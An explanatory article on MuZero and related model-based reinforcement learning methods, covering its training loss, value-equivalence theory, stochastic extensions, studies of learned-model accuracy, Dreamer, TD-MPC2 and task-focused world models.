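
By the twelfth simulation, the detour scores 1.22 and the direct route 1.19. This time the search goes one step beyond the hallway and finds the reward there, which is worth 0.9 from the door. That raises the detour's average to 0.54.

The search has now tried the direct route ten times and the detour twice. Early in Atari training, MuZero chooses each action with probability proportional to its count, so the robot would take the direct route with probability 5/6. Later in training it squares the counts, which raises that probability to 96%, and finally it raises them to the fourth power.

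### One training update

Suppose the robot happens to draw the detour, then takes the direct action from the hallway to the desk. MuZero stores the observations, actions and rewards, along with the policy and value that each search produced. To train on this short trajectory, it encodes only the observation from the door. It then applies g twice, using the actions the robot really took, and compares its predictions with these targets:

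| Steps into the model | Reward target | Value target | Policy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (door) | None | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | Search counts: 5/6 direct, 1/6 detour |
| 1 (hallway) | 0 | 1 | Search counts at the hallway |
| 2 (desk) | 1 | 0 | None |

The loss adds up the errors at every step, plus a penalty on large network weights θ:

loss = Σ_k [ l_r(u_(t+k), r^k) + l_v(z_(t+k), v^k) + l_p(π_(t+k), p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

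Here u is the observed reward, z is the value target, π is the search policy, and this c is a separate constant. MuZero trains on five imagined steps. In Atari, z is the discounted sum of rewards over the next ten real steps, plus the discounted value that a search estimated for the position after those steps. In board games, z is the final result.

The model valued the hallway at 0.2 and the target is 1, a squared error of 0.64. Reducing that error changes all three functions, because the model computed the hallway's latent state by applying g to the encoded view of the door. The camera image from the hallway is not an input to this update, so it can affect the model only through the reward, the value target and the search policy. If none of these depends on the vase, the loss does not train the model to keep track of it.

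The value target for the door is 0.9, the return the robot got, although the best possible return is 1. MuZero therefore learns values for the policy that produced its data, including that policy's exploratory moves.

### The original results

In 2019, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs more time to search in Go, MuZero kept up with AlphaZero, which used the real rules, even at about 100 times the search time used in training.

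Atari scores are usually rescaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median across the 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent, and it beat R2D2 in 42 games. It did worse than the human tester in six games, and scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points require a long series of correct moves. The variant MuZero Reanalyze re-ran the search on stored experience with the latest network. Trained on 200 million frames per game instead of 20 billion, it had a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free agent trained on the same amount.

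Searching at decision time mattered less in Atari than in Go, and Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. Search was still important for producing training targets. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a version of MuZero trained by Q-learning without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

### A link to proper value equivalence

MuZero's value and reward targets resemble the requirements of proper value equivalence, and in 2021 Grimm and colleagues made the connection precise. They simplify the loss at a state to

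ℓ = Σ_k [ (V_(t+k) − v(z^k))² + (r_(t+k) − r̃(z^k))² ]

where z^k is the latent state after k steps, v and r̃ are the predicted value and reward, and V is the value target. For the behaviour policy π, they prove that

‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖² ≤ C · E[ℓ]

The left side is the squared proper value-equivalence error over K Bellman updates in the model, and v_π is the policy's true value function.

The proof uses the fact that an average of squared errors is at least as large as the square of the average error, so a small loss means that the average predictions are close to the average targets. When the model takes no steps, this implies that v is close to its own update in the environment, and so to the true value function. When the model takes K steps, it implies that they lead to states of about the right value. Adding these errors to the reward errors gives the bound.

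With MuZero's Atari settings, the formula for the constant C gives a value of more than 4,700, so the loss must be tiny before the bound guarantees much. The bound also applies only to the behaviour policy, whereas a search compares many courses of action.

The simplified loss leaves out the policy term. It also uses squared errors, whereas MuZero in Atari predicts a distribution over possible values and rewards. Grimm and colleagues assume that the search's value estimates equal the network's and that value errors are spread fairly evenly across states. They average over states that the current policy visits, but MuZero also trains on stored games from earlier policies.

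Another step in the proof treats the model's average prediction along recorded actions as what the model would predict if the policy were choosing actions inside it. This is harmless only in a predictable environment. In a random environment, the two predictions can differ because the agent chose the recorded actions after seeing outcomes that the model never receives.

### When one predicted future isn't enough

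MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state, even when the real outcome depends on a die roll. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a single state can be enough to predict expected values one step ahead. If the real next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, the model can return a state worth 0.5. Their proof requires a continuous range of states and a value function without jumps, which ensures that some state has exactly the average value.

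A search needs more than that average if the agent will see the outcome before its next action. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The agent's best policy in the forest, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, earns 0.5 on average, so it should stay at home.

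Suppose a model like MuZero's learns from an agent that makes the right choice in the forest 90% of the time. Nine tenths of the hugs in its training data are with teddies, so it predicts 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for "visit, then hug", and a planner using it goes to the forest. The prediction is accurate for the recorded experience but wrong for planning, because the recorded agent's action depended on which bear it saw. An agent that committed to a hug before seeing the bear would earn 0.25 on average.

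Rezende and colleagues found this failure when they trained a policy inside such a model. The policy earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted more. In a separate test with a planner, the model misled the agent only when the search was at least three steps deep.

Correcting the prediction to 0.25 would keep the agent at home, but the model would still undervalue the forest because it cannot represent the agent looking at the bear before acting. Rezende and colleagues have the model also predict a variable that comes between what the agent sees and what it does, such as the action it intends before any random exploration. The search can then plan separately for the case where the intended action is to hug and the case where it is to run.

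### Stochastic MuZero

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) instead changes the model to represent chance directly. Its algorithm, Stochastic MuZero, splits each transition in two. The agent's action leads to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between points where the agent chooses an action and points where the search draws an outcome from the model's probabilities.

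In the bear example, visiting the forest leads to an afterstate with two equally likely outcomes. The search can choose to hug after one and run after the other, which gives the correct value of 0.5.

The model has to learn what the possible outcomes are. During training, an encoder maps the next observation to one of a fixed set of codes, and another part of the network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021) had already searched over discrete codes of this kind in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*. Stochastic MuZero's loss adds terms for the codes and for the afterstate's value, but doesn't require the model to reconstruct the observation.

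Julian Schrittwieser reported in a 2022 blog post that Stochastic MuZero's model used 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and one in Go. Stochastic MuZero matched MuZero at Go. With a far smaller search, it outperformed the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a backgammon program that examines several million positions per move. It did much better than MuZero in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts its average score at about 510,000.

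### Value-aware losses with random models

Letting the model generate random outcomes can bias the training loss. In 2023, *λ-models* argued that MuZero's loss is biased in random environments, and reported that the bias affected performance when simulated robots' actions were noisy. The 2025 paper by Voelcker and colleagues, which shares most of its authors with *λ-models*, instead attributes the bias to randomness in the model, which can cause it even when the environment is predictable. A deterministic model avoids the bias even when the environment is random.

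In the earlier example of a next state worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, a model that samples from the true probabilities had a higher loss (0.5) than one that always predicts 0.4 (0.26). Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions, which one can estimate by sampling the model more than once. That variance is 0.25 for the first model and zero for the second, so the corrected losses are 0.25 and 0.26, and the accurate model now has the lower loss.

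MuZero uses the same loss to train its value function, and the correction isn't enough there. Even a perfect stochastic model will sometimes sample the state worth 0 when the real outcome was the state worth 1. Training then pulls the two values towards each other. The correction can make the average value right without making either state's value right, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning values separately, from states the model didn't predict.

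It isn't clear how much of this applies to Stochastic MuZero. The proofs assume that the model's sample is independent of the real outcome, but Stochastic MuZero's model receives a code for that outcome during training.

On small random MDPs, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values except when transitions were nearly deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also tested seven tasks in which a simulated humanoid or dog had to move. With random models, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved results for the humanoid but made less difference for the dog. Although the simulator is deterministic, random models worked better than deterministic ones for the dog, possibly because randomness makes it harder for the learned values to exploit the model's errors.

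### Making the latent states consistent

Early in training, value targets are poor and rewards may be rare, so MuZero's loss gives the model little to learn from. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a consistency loss that requires the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next real observation. Voelcker and colleagues write a simple version of such losses as

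‖ g^m(h(x)) − h(x′) ‖²

where g^m is m steps of the dynamics function along the recorded actions and x′ is the observation m steps after x. Training holds the second term fixed. This is the self-prediction that Ni and colleagues found in many other methods. In the robot's training update, the hallway image would now matter, because its encoding would be the target for the latent state predicted from the door. The model still wouldn't have to predict the image itself.

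In a random environment, the consistency loss can conflict with accurate value prediction. Suppose the next latent state is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and both are worth 1. The best single prediction under the consistency loss is their average, 0, but the network might give that state a value of 0 instead of 1. The consistency and value losses are sure to agree only if value is a linear function of the latent state, plus a constant.

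Later methods kept the consistency loss anyway. TD-MPC (2022) combines it with a MuZero-style value loss for robots with continuous movements, and repeatedly refines a planned action sequence instead of using tree search. Voelcker and colleagues needed a loss of this kind to get more than trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers EfficientZero alongside Sampled MuZero, which handles action sets too large to list, and Gumbel MuZero, which is designed to learn from very few simulations.

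The value loss may add little when a model is also trained with a consistency loss. *λ-models* compared training with both losses against training with the consistency loss alone on three simulated robots. Adding the value loss helped only on the hardest task, making a humanoid run. With smaller networks, MuZero's value loss also gave a clear advantage on the two easier robots, as one would expect if value-aware training matters most when a model can't represent everything.

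## How accurate is MuZero's model away from its own play?

MuZero trains its model only on sequences of actions the agent took, for a few imagined steps at a time. During search, it also uses the model to evaluate actions the agent has rarely or never taken. The model could be wrong about these because the training data contained too few examples for the loss to require accuracy there, or because the loss did require accuracy but training didn't achieve it. A larger network or longer training might fix the second problem, but the first requires different data or a different loss.

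### Measuring the error

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured these errors directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and in Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball to knock out bricks. They saved each agent's networks at several points in training so they could test early and late models.

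Their test takes a sequence of h actions and compares the rewards it earns in the real game with the rewards the model predicts. The value prediction error is

| Σ_k γ^(k−1) · (u_(t+k) − r^k) |, summed over k = 1, …, h

where u is the real reward and r^k the predicted one. MuZero's separate value estimates play no part in it.

Suppose the robot from the earlier examples takes the detour and then goes to the desk, for rewards of 0 and 1, and its model predicts 0.1 and 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true total is 0.9 and the predicted total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so the error is 0.08. To score a whole policy, He and colleagues average the signed differences over the sequences the policy would produce, then take the absolute value. If the model also overestimates the direct route by 0.08, a policy that chooses between the two routes by tossing a fair coin at the door has an error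 of zero, because the differences cancel. A small policy error therefore doesn't show that the model predicts each sequence accurately.

### The agent's own policy, and others

Jinke He and colleagues first tested each model on the policy its agent was following at the time, including search. They looked up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and up to 5 in Breakout, as in training. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew as the horizon lengthened. Some of that growth may just be per-step errors adding up, since a constant error of 0.01 per step comes to about 0.1 over ten steps.

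This result points to a failure of training, because the actions came from the policy that was collecting the data and the loss covered that horizon. The bias that Voelcker and colleagues found in MuZero's loss can't explain the result, because it arises only when the model generates random outcomes, and MuZero's model is deterministic. Small networks may have contributed, since the latent state had only 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander.

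Next, He and colleagues tested all 256 possible sequences of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in each of the other two games. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable and the alternatives rarer in its data. The first explanation fits these results better. The loss averages over recorded experience, so mistakes about actions the agent rarely takes have little effect on it.

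In a third test, He and colleagues used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. Early models had large errors on later policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When they extended the horizon to 50 steps, errors became much larger and the mismatch between models and policies became more pronounced.

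This is a problem for an agent that uses planning to improve, because it has to identify better policies before trying them, and its model evaluates untried policies poorly.

### An error the data almost never reveals

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a model can be badly wrong without raising the loss. The example is a game of H moves, each left or right. The reward is 1 if the last move is left and 0 if it is right. A faulty model is correct except that it predicts a reward of 100 for going right every time. The loss, a simplified version of MuZero's, compares predicted and real rewards along the recorded actions until the game ends. If the data come from random play, only one game in 2^H exposes the fault, or about one in a million with 20 moves. Until the data include such a game, the faulty model has exactly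 the same loss as the true one, and a planner that uses it will go right 20 times and earn nothing.

The data don't lack examples of either move, because random play tries both equally often at every step. The real game has only one state at each step, whereas the faulty model's state records every move so far. A model trained to predict the next state would soon learn this difference, but the reward loss can't detect it because it doesn't compare states.

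With unlimited random play, even this loss would require correct rewards for every sequence of actions in a deterministic game. What the loss requires therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the formula. Some errors lie between the two explanations because the loss would penalise them eventually, but not within any realistic amount of training. MuZero's actual loss also includes value targets and covers only a few steps ahead, so Jiang's example is a warning about the type of loss, not a prediction about a particular game.

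### Searching without the policy prior

Action probabilities called the policy prior guide MuZero's search. To test how much the search depends on them, He and colleagues replaced the learned prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of imagined paths with estimates from playing random moves inside the model. The search then relied mostly on the model. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the game's true rules.

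With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior restored, search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but by much less than search with the true rules did. It never beat the prior alone in Breakout.

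This test is harsh because the random moves continued for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, in a model trained to look 10 steps ahead, and because random moves are unlike anything a trained agent does. MuZero's normal search, which uses both the prior and the value network, played much better than the prior alone in all three games. The failure shows that the model can't support a search that starts from scratch, but the model may still be useful in the search MuZero actually runs.

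The prior protects the search by lowering the scores of unlikely actions, so the search tries them later. Suppose the search values two actions equally, and the prior gives one 99% and the other 1%. Under MuZero's scoring formula, the search doesn't try the unlikely action until 0.01 exceeds 0.99/(1 + N), where N is the number of times it has tried the other action. That takes about 99 simulations. With a uniform prior, the search would try the second action on its second simulation.

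The model predicts best for the actions that the prior favours, because MuZero trains the prior to imitate its search, and the search chooses the moves that become the model's training data. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found smaller value prediction errors on paths that the search explored under the learned prior than on paths it explored under the uniform one. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the prior also screens out illegal moves deeper in the tree, because the network learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its data.

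MuZero's value function also becomes unreliable away from the agent's own play. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the search in trained MuZero agents with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries every action. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. With the simulator, the value function was the only learned part left, so it must have misjudged positions that the agent's own policy would rarely reach. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, looking at all five moves and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the prior without any search. The learned model is unreliable away from the agent's own play too, since the search tested by He and colleagues failed even with the value network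 removed.

### What planning contributes

If the model is reliable only near the agent's current policy, what does planning with it achieve? Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used search for some purposes but not others, on eight tasks including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that an untrained agent gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

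| Search for training targets | Search to choose moves in training | Search to choose moves in testing | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, by supplying better targets and data. Search during testing was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright. Agents trained with a search tree only two steps deep did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go.

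MuZero can improve with a model that is accurate for only a few steps near its current policy. Each search improves the policy slightly, the agent acts on that improvement, and the new data correct the model in the region the agent has just entered. MuZero therefore never has to use the model to evaluate a distant policy. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the networks a richer way to represent values and policies, rather than by finding better plans.

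Giving a trained agent the perfect simulator at test time raised the median score by only about two percentage points. *Ms. Pacman* was an exception. Its score more than doubled with 625 simulations per move, but in that game the simulator provided hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. With the learned model, 625 simulations per move gave slightly lower scores than the usual number, possibly because errors build up along longer simulated paths.

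### Looking inside the latent states

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined the latent states themselves. They trained MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with latent states of only four or eight numbers. They then traced one successful run in two ways. In the first, they encoded every real observation along the way. In the second, they encoded only the first observation and let the dynamics function imagine the rest. The two paths should ideally have matched, but they separated, and the imagined one ended up in a completely different region of the latent space. MuZero's loss has no term that keeps them together.

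Yet the imagined path could be useful, since two different latent states can give the same rewards, values and policy. De Vries and colleagues tested this by "blindfolding" trained agents, so that they saw the true state only once every so many steps and relied on the model in between. All the agents kept solving Mountain Car when they saw the true state every 10 steps, although training had covered predictions only 3 steps ahead. One agent, trained with a consistency loss like EfficientZero's, managed with 200 steps between observations. These results come from a single run. They don't conflict with the errors that He and colleagues found on other policies, because a blindfolded agent still follows its own policy.

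Adding either the consistency loss or a loss for reconstructing observations made MuZero learn faster on Mountain Car but didn't help on Cart Pole, probably because rewards are much rarer in Mountain Car. Hamrick and colleagues also tried a reconstruction loss on five of their tasks. It made the model somewhat more accurate, and the agent usually started improving sooner, but final scores hardly changed.

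Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to turn latent states back into boards and screens for 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves but were blurry after about 20. The Atari screens were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout. The decoder's loss also trained the rest of the network, so ordinary MuZero probably keeps less of this detail. Errors were generally larger on positions from the beginning of training, which the final agent no longer reached. The network had presumably seen such positions earlier, but it was no longer being trained to predict them accurately.

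Guei and colleagues also asked why MuZero plays so well despite these errors. Part of the reason is that a search averages many value estimates. In Go, the estimates for imagined positions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average of 15 or 30 of them was much more accurate than a typical single estimate. Errors of +0.3 and −0.2, for example, average to 0.05. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction. These comparisons measured error against the network's own value for the real position, not the eventual result, so they would not detect a mistake that the network makes about both real and imagined positions.

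In Gomoku, the search trees contained impossible positions, with stones on occupied points or moves played after someone had won. The boards decoded from these positions were blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about 10 moves past the end of the game, which helps explain why the impossible positions did so little harm.

How much an inaccurate model hurt play varied from game to game. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but in Breakout and *Ms. Pacman* performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move. The complete failures that He and colleagues saw in Lunar Lander and Breakout may therefore be a poor guide to board games. Their three games are also deterministic and fully visible to the agent, so they can't be used to study errors caused by chance, as in the example of the forest and the bears. None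 of these studies tested a full-size Go or chess agent on policies unlike its own.

### The same problem in robot planners

Recent work has found a related problem in TD-MPC2, the successor to the robot planner TD-MPC. TD-MPC2 trains its policy network to maximise estimated values, rather than to imitate the planner as MuZero does. The value function is supposed to evaluate this policy, but it learns from data the planner collects, and the policy never acts by itself.

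*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared those value estimates with the returns the policy network actually achieved. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot, 231% too high for a trotting dog and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 controls. A model-free agent tends to correct such errors because it visits the overvalued states and learns their true value. A planner can look ahead, find a better route and never visit those states, so the error stays in the value function and misleads the agent when it starts from somewhere else. Lin and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the policy network close to the actions in the stored data. Performance improved substantially, particularly on the humanoid tasks, as one would expect if the mismatch was the cause.

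Search at test time also matters more here than in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) attributes much of TD-MPC2's performance on difficult movement tasks to planning while acting, because the policy network performs much worse than the planner.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) tested how well TD-MPC2 could estimate the value of a much stronger policy on a simulated dog-running task. A version trained without the planner gave almost the same value to every episode, far below what the policy earned. The version trained with the planner also underestimated the policy, but by much less. The planner tries many random action sequences, so its data cover more of what a better policy would do. Missing data is therefore the more likely cause of the larger error, because the two versions differed in how they gathered experience.

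## Does predicting less work better in practice?

In theory, an agent can plan perfectly with a model that gets only rewards and values right. A model trained only on those quantities can use all its capacity for the task, because it doesn't have to predict observations. But rewards carry little information about the environment, so the model may learn slowly, and it may leave out things that the agent's next task depends on.

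The video game *Minecraft* is an extreme case of scarce rewards. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer to find diamonds in the game. An episode can last 36,000 steps, and at each step Dreamer sees an image made of 12,288 numbers. It gets one reward for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, plus tiny rewards for changes in health. Before the first log, a model that learns only from rewards has almost nothing to learn from, while a model that predicts images has thousands of targets at every step.

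### Dreamer with and without reconstruction

Dreamer uses each latent state to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation with a decoder. It trains a policy network and a value network on short sequences of predicted latent states, then acts by following the policy directly, whereas MuZero searches before acting. With the same settings throughout, Dreamer performed well on more than 150 tasks and beat MuZero on Atari with far less computation. It was also the first program to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks.

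Hafner and colleagues tested which predictions Dreamer relied on by training two altered versions on 14 varied tasks. In one, reconstruction errors no longer changed the latent states. In the other, errors in predicted rewards and values no longer did. In both versions, the networks making those predictions still trained, but they had to use whatever the latent states already contained. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, so its policy could learn most of what it needed from latent states that the task had little influence on.

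This result may not apply to agents designed to learn from rewards. One of Dreamer's losses makes latent states easier to predict, which tends to remove detail from them. Without reconstruction, little besides rewards and values counteracts that loss. MuZero also learns from a policy target that its search provides at every step.

The result also doesn't show that agents need to predict pixels. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) describes Dreamer-CDP, a version of Dreamer that predicts internal representations instead of reconstructing images. Earlier versions without reconstruction had consistently done worse on hard benchmarks, but Dreamer-CDP closed the gap. Dreamer may just need a detailed target at every step, whether or not that target is an image.

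### New levels and new tasks

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea on MuZero using Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames, then played levels it hadn't seen. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

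| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also predicts rewards and values five steps ahead | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the model to pick out the observation that followed from among unrelated ones. All three additions helped, but the two that work on latent states helped about twice as much as reconstruction. With the contrastive loss, MuZero needed a third of the frames to match the final score it reached without it. Agents with the additions also generally did better on new levels than agents without them that were equally good on the training levels, so the additions did more than speed up training.

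Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to turn MuZero's latent states into images, without letting the decoder affect the rest of the network. In the game Chaser, ordinary MuZero's latent state gave the character's exact position at the current step, but its predictions of later steps did not. Adding the reconstruction loss kept the position clear several steps ahead. The character's position matters for the score, so rewards and values had been too weak a signal for ordinary MuZero to learn something it needed.

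The extra losses helped more when the training data was more varied. With only 10 training levels per game, they barely improved scores on new levels, but with 100 or more, scores improved substantially. Ten levels may be too few to show which details stay useful from one level to the next.

The extra losses helped much less when the task changed. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns either 10 or 45 tasks, such as pushing an object, and then faces tasks with new reward functions. Without further training, MuZero succeeded on the new tasks 26.5% of the time after learning 10 tasks and 17.7% after learning 45. With reconstruction, it succeeded 25.0% and 18.5% of the time. When the agents could practise the new tasks, those with reconstruction ended with somewhat higher success rates (97.5% against 94.1% after learning 10 tasks, and 81.7% against 76.7% after learning 45), but they did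 no better over the practice period as a whole.

One explanation is that training on old rewards gives too much weight to features that mattered for the old tasks. Another is that the training data cover too little of what the new tasks involve. Anand and colleagues also point out that an agent that knows exactly how objects move still has to discover what the new task rewards. The Meta-World results therefore don't show how much a broader model would help an agent that already knew its new goal.

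### Leaving out features

The case for smaller models is clearest when someone already knows which features matter. Alver and Precup show that such a model can greatly reduce the data an agent needs. For a planner that estimates transition probabilities from samples, the number of samples needed to get the optimal action values right to within ε grows in proportion to

|F||A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where |F| is the number of states the model distinguishes and |A| the number of actions. Ten irrelevant yes-or-no features therefore multiply the samples needed by 1,024. Extra features also give the planner more policies to choose from, and so more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the estimates.

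These savings apply to a model that learns about every state separately. A neural network can apply what it learns on a cloudy day to a clear one, so ignoring irrelevant features should save it less. Alver and Precup therefore also trained networks, using rules of thumb to make them model only the relevant features. Planning with these models was robust to changes in the environment and to errors that build up over several imagined steps. A detailed model can learn irrelevant regularities that hold only during training. Their test environments included small grid worlds with obstacles of different colours, where relevant features are much easier to identify than in a kitchen.

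Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, try to find the relevant variables automatically. They define a task's minimal sufficient variables as those that directly affect the reward, plus any that directly affect those variables one step earlier. For the robot and the vase, this leaves only the robot's location. As written, the definition doesn't go back far enough for some tasks. If the robot needed a key to open a door on its way to the desk, the definition would include the robot's location and the door but not the key.

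The method starts with Dreamer, including its reconstruction loss, and adds a mask that gives each latent number a weight between 0 and 1. The mask is trained to keep enough information to predict rewards and identify the task, with a penalty for every number it lets through. The model still learns from whole observations, but the policy receives only the masked state, which is a small part of what the model has learned.

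In a block-stacking task, the masked state matched the true positions and orientations of the blocks and the gripper almost one to one. It didn't capture the blocks' size, which never changed, or whether the gripper was open. Missing the gripper's state seems more serious, since a robot has to close its gripper to lift anything. Feng and colleagues suggest that the signal was too fine for their method to pick up.

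Their agent learned faster than the alternatives on most robot tasks, though TD-MPC2 beat it on a hard reaching task. It also learned new tasks with less practice, including pushing a coffee cup after training that had involved neither coffee nor pushing. Of the three terms they tested removing from the model's loss, the mask was the one whose removal most reduced performance on new tasks, which supports the case for a compact state. But the agent also chose informative experiments and followed a planned order of tasks, and performance also fell without these, so the overall gains can't be attributed to the compact state alone.

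### Leaving out actions

A model can also save computation by predicting the effects of only some actions. In the earlier robot arm example, the arm failed despite having a perfect simulator because a separate filter chose the wrong actions to consider. In the main experiments from the same paper, Khetarpal and colleagues gave a language model a written description of a simulated table, and it both listed the possible actions and predicted what each would lead to. The "full" model made the same kind of predictions without first filtering the actions. A planner used each model to try to move coloured blocks close together, with only four simulations per search.

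With three blocks, the full model never found a rewarding state. The partial model found one after 2.75 simulations on average, and the arm then completed the task in five steps. The partial model used slightly more language-model calls (43 against 40) because listing the possible actions also takes calls. When a hand-written program supplied a perfect list, 16 calls were enough. The partial model also earned more reward in harder versions: 1.56 against 0.79 with five blocks, and 0.21 against −0.84 with seven. These are averages over only four runs, and the seven-block results varied widely.

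Filtering helps because the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. If one sequence of five actions solves a task, random guessing among 20 actions takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million tries on average. If a filter leaves only four actions, it takes 4⁵ = 1,024. But if the filter removes a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore occasionally let the search try actions the filter removed, and adjust how often it does so. They prove that this multiplies the number of tries by at most about e(2L + 3) for plans of length L. For L = 5 the factor is about 35, so a search with a correct filter would still need at most about 36,000 tries.

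They also prove that some agents must hold a partial model. Their theorem concerns intents, which are the intended results of actions, such as having the red block in the gripper. An agent that reliably completes long sequences of intents must have a policy from which an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities for the actions involved. The method adapts the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues. Each goal makes the agent bet on whether an action will have a certain result more than k times in n attempts, and the value of k at which the agent changes its bet reveals the probability. Apart from errors that become rarer as n grows, the estimate is within

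φ = ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)))

of the true probability, where ζ is the largest shortfall in the agent's chance of success. With n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, φ is about 0.055. Four times as many attempts would halve it.

Unlike Richens and colleagues, Khetarpal and colleagues let the agent exceed its regret limit on some goals, which is more realistic. Their proof assumes that these failures are independent across goals. That is a strong assumption, because all the bets about one action test the same knowledge. An agent that was wrong about how the red block slides would probably fail many of those bets together.

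The theorem guarantees nothing about actions that the agent can't perform reliably. It also has little bearing on the experiments, which test a language model's predictions, not what a competent agent's policy contains. The partial model leaves out actions, not parts of the state, so the experiments also don't test whether a model can ignore the colour of the table.

### Predicting only which option wins

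Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, go further and drop every prediction except the one used to make the choice. They study AI agents that do machine-learning research by writing programs, running them and improving the best ones. A run can take hours, so some agents use a language model to reason about how two programs would behave, then run only the likely winner. Lee and colleagues instead train a model to predict each program's chance of winning directly.

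They prove that predicting the run first can't beat the best possible direct choice. Let X be everything the selector sees, including the task and both programs, and let η_k(X) be the probability that program k wins. If the selector picks program k with probability π_k(X), its accuracy is

E[ Σ_k π_k(X) η_k(X) ] ≤ E[ max_k η_k(X) ]

If the first program has a 70% chance of winning given X, no selector can be right more than 70% of the time in such cases. An imagined run can't raise this limit, because the selector computes it from X alone. Only new evidence, such as a short trial run, could do so.

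This limit applies to a selector that makes perfect use of its inputs, and real selectors don't. In chess, looking ahead greatly improves play even though it adds no evidence, since the position already determines which moves are best. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning about a run could similarly bring a real selector closer to the limit.

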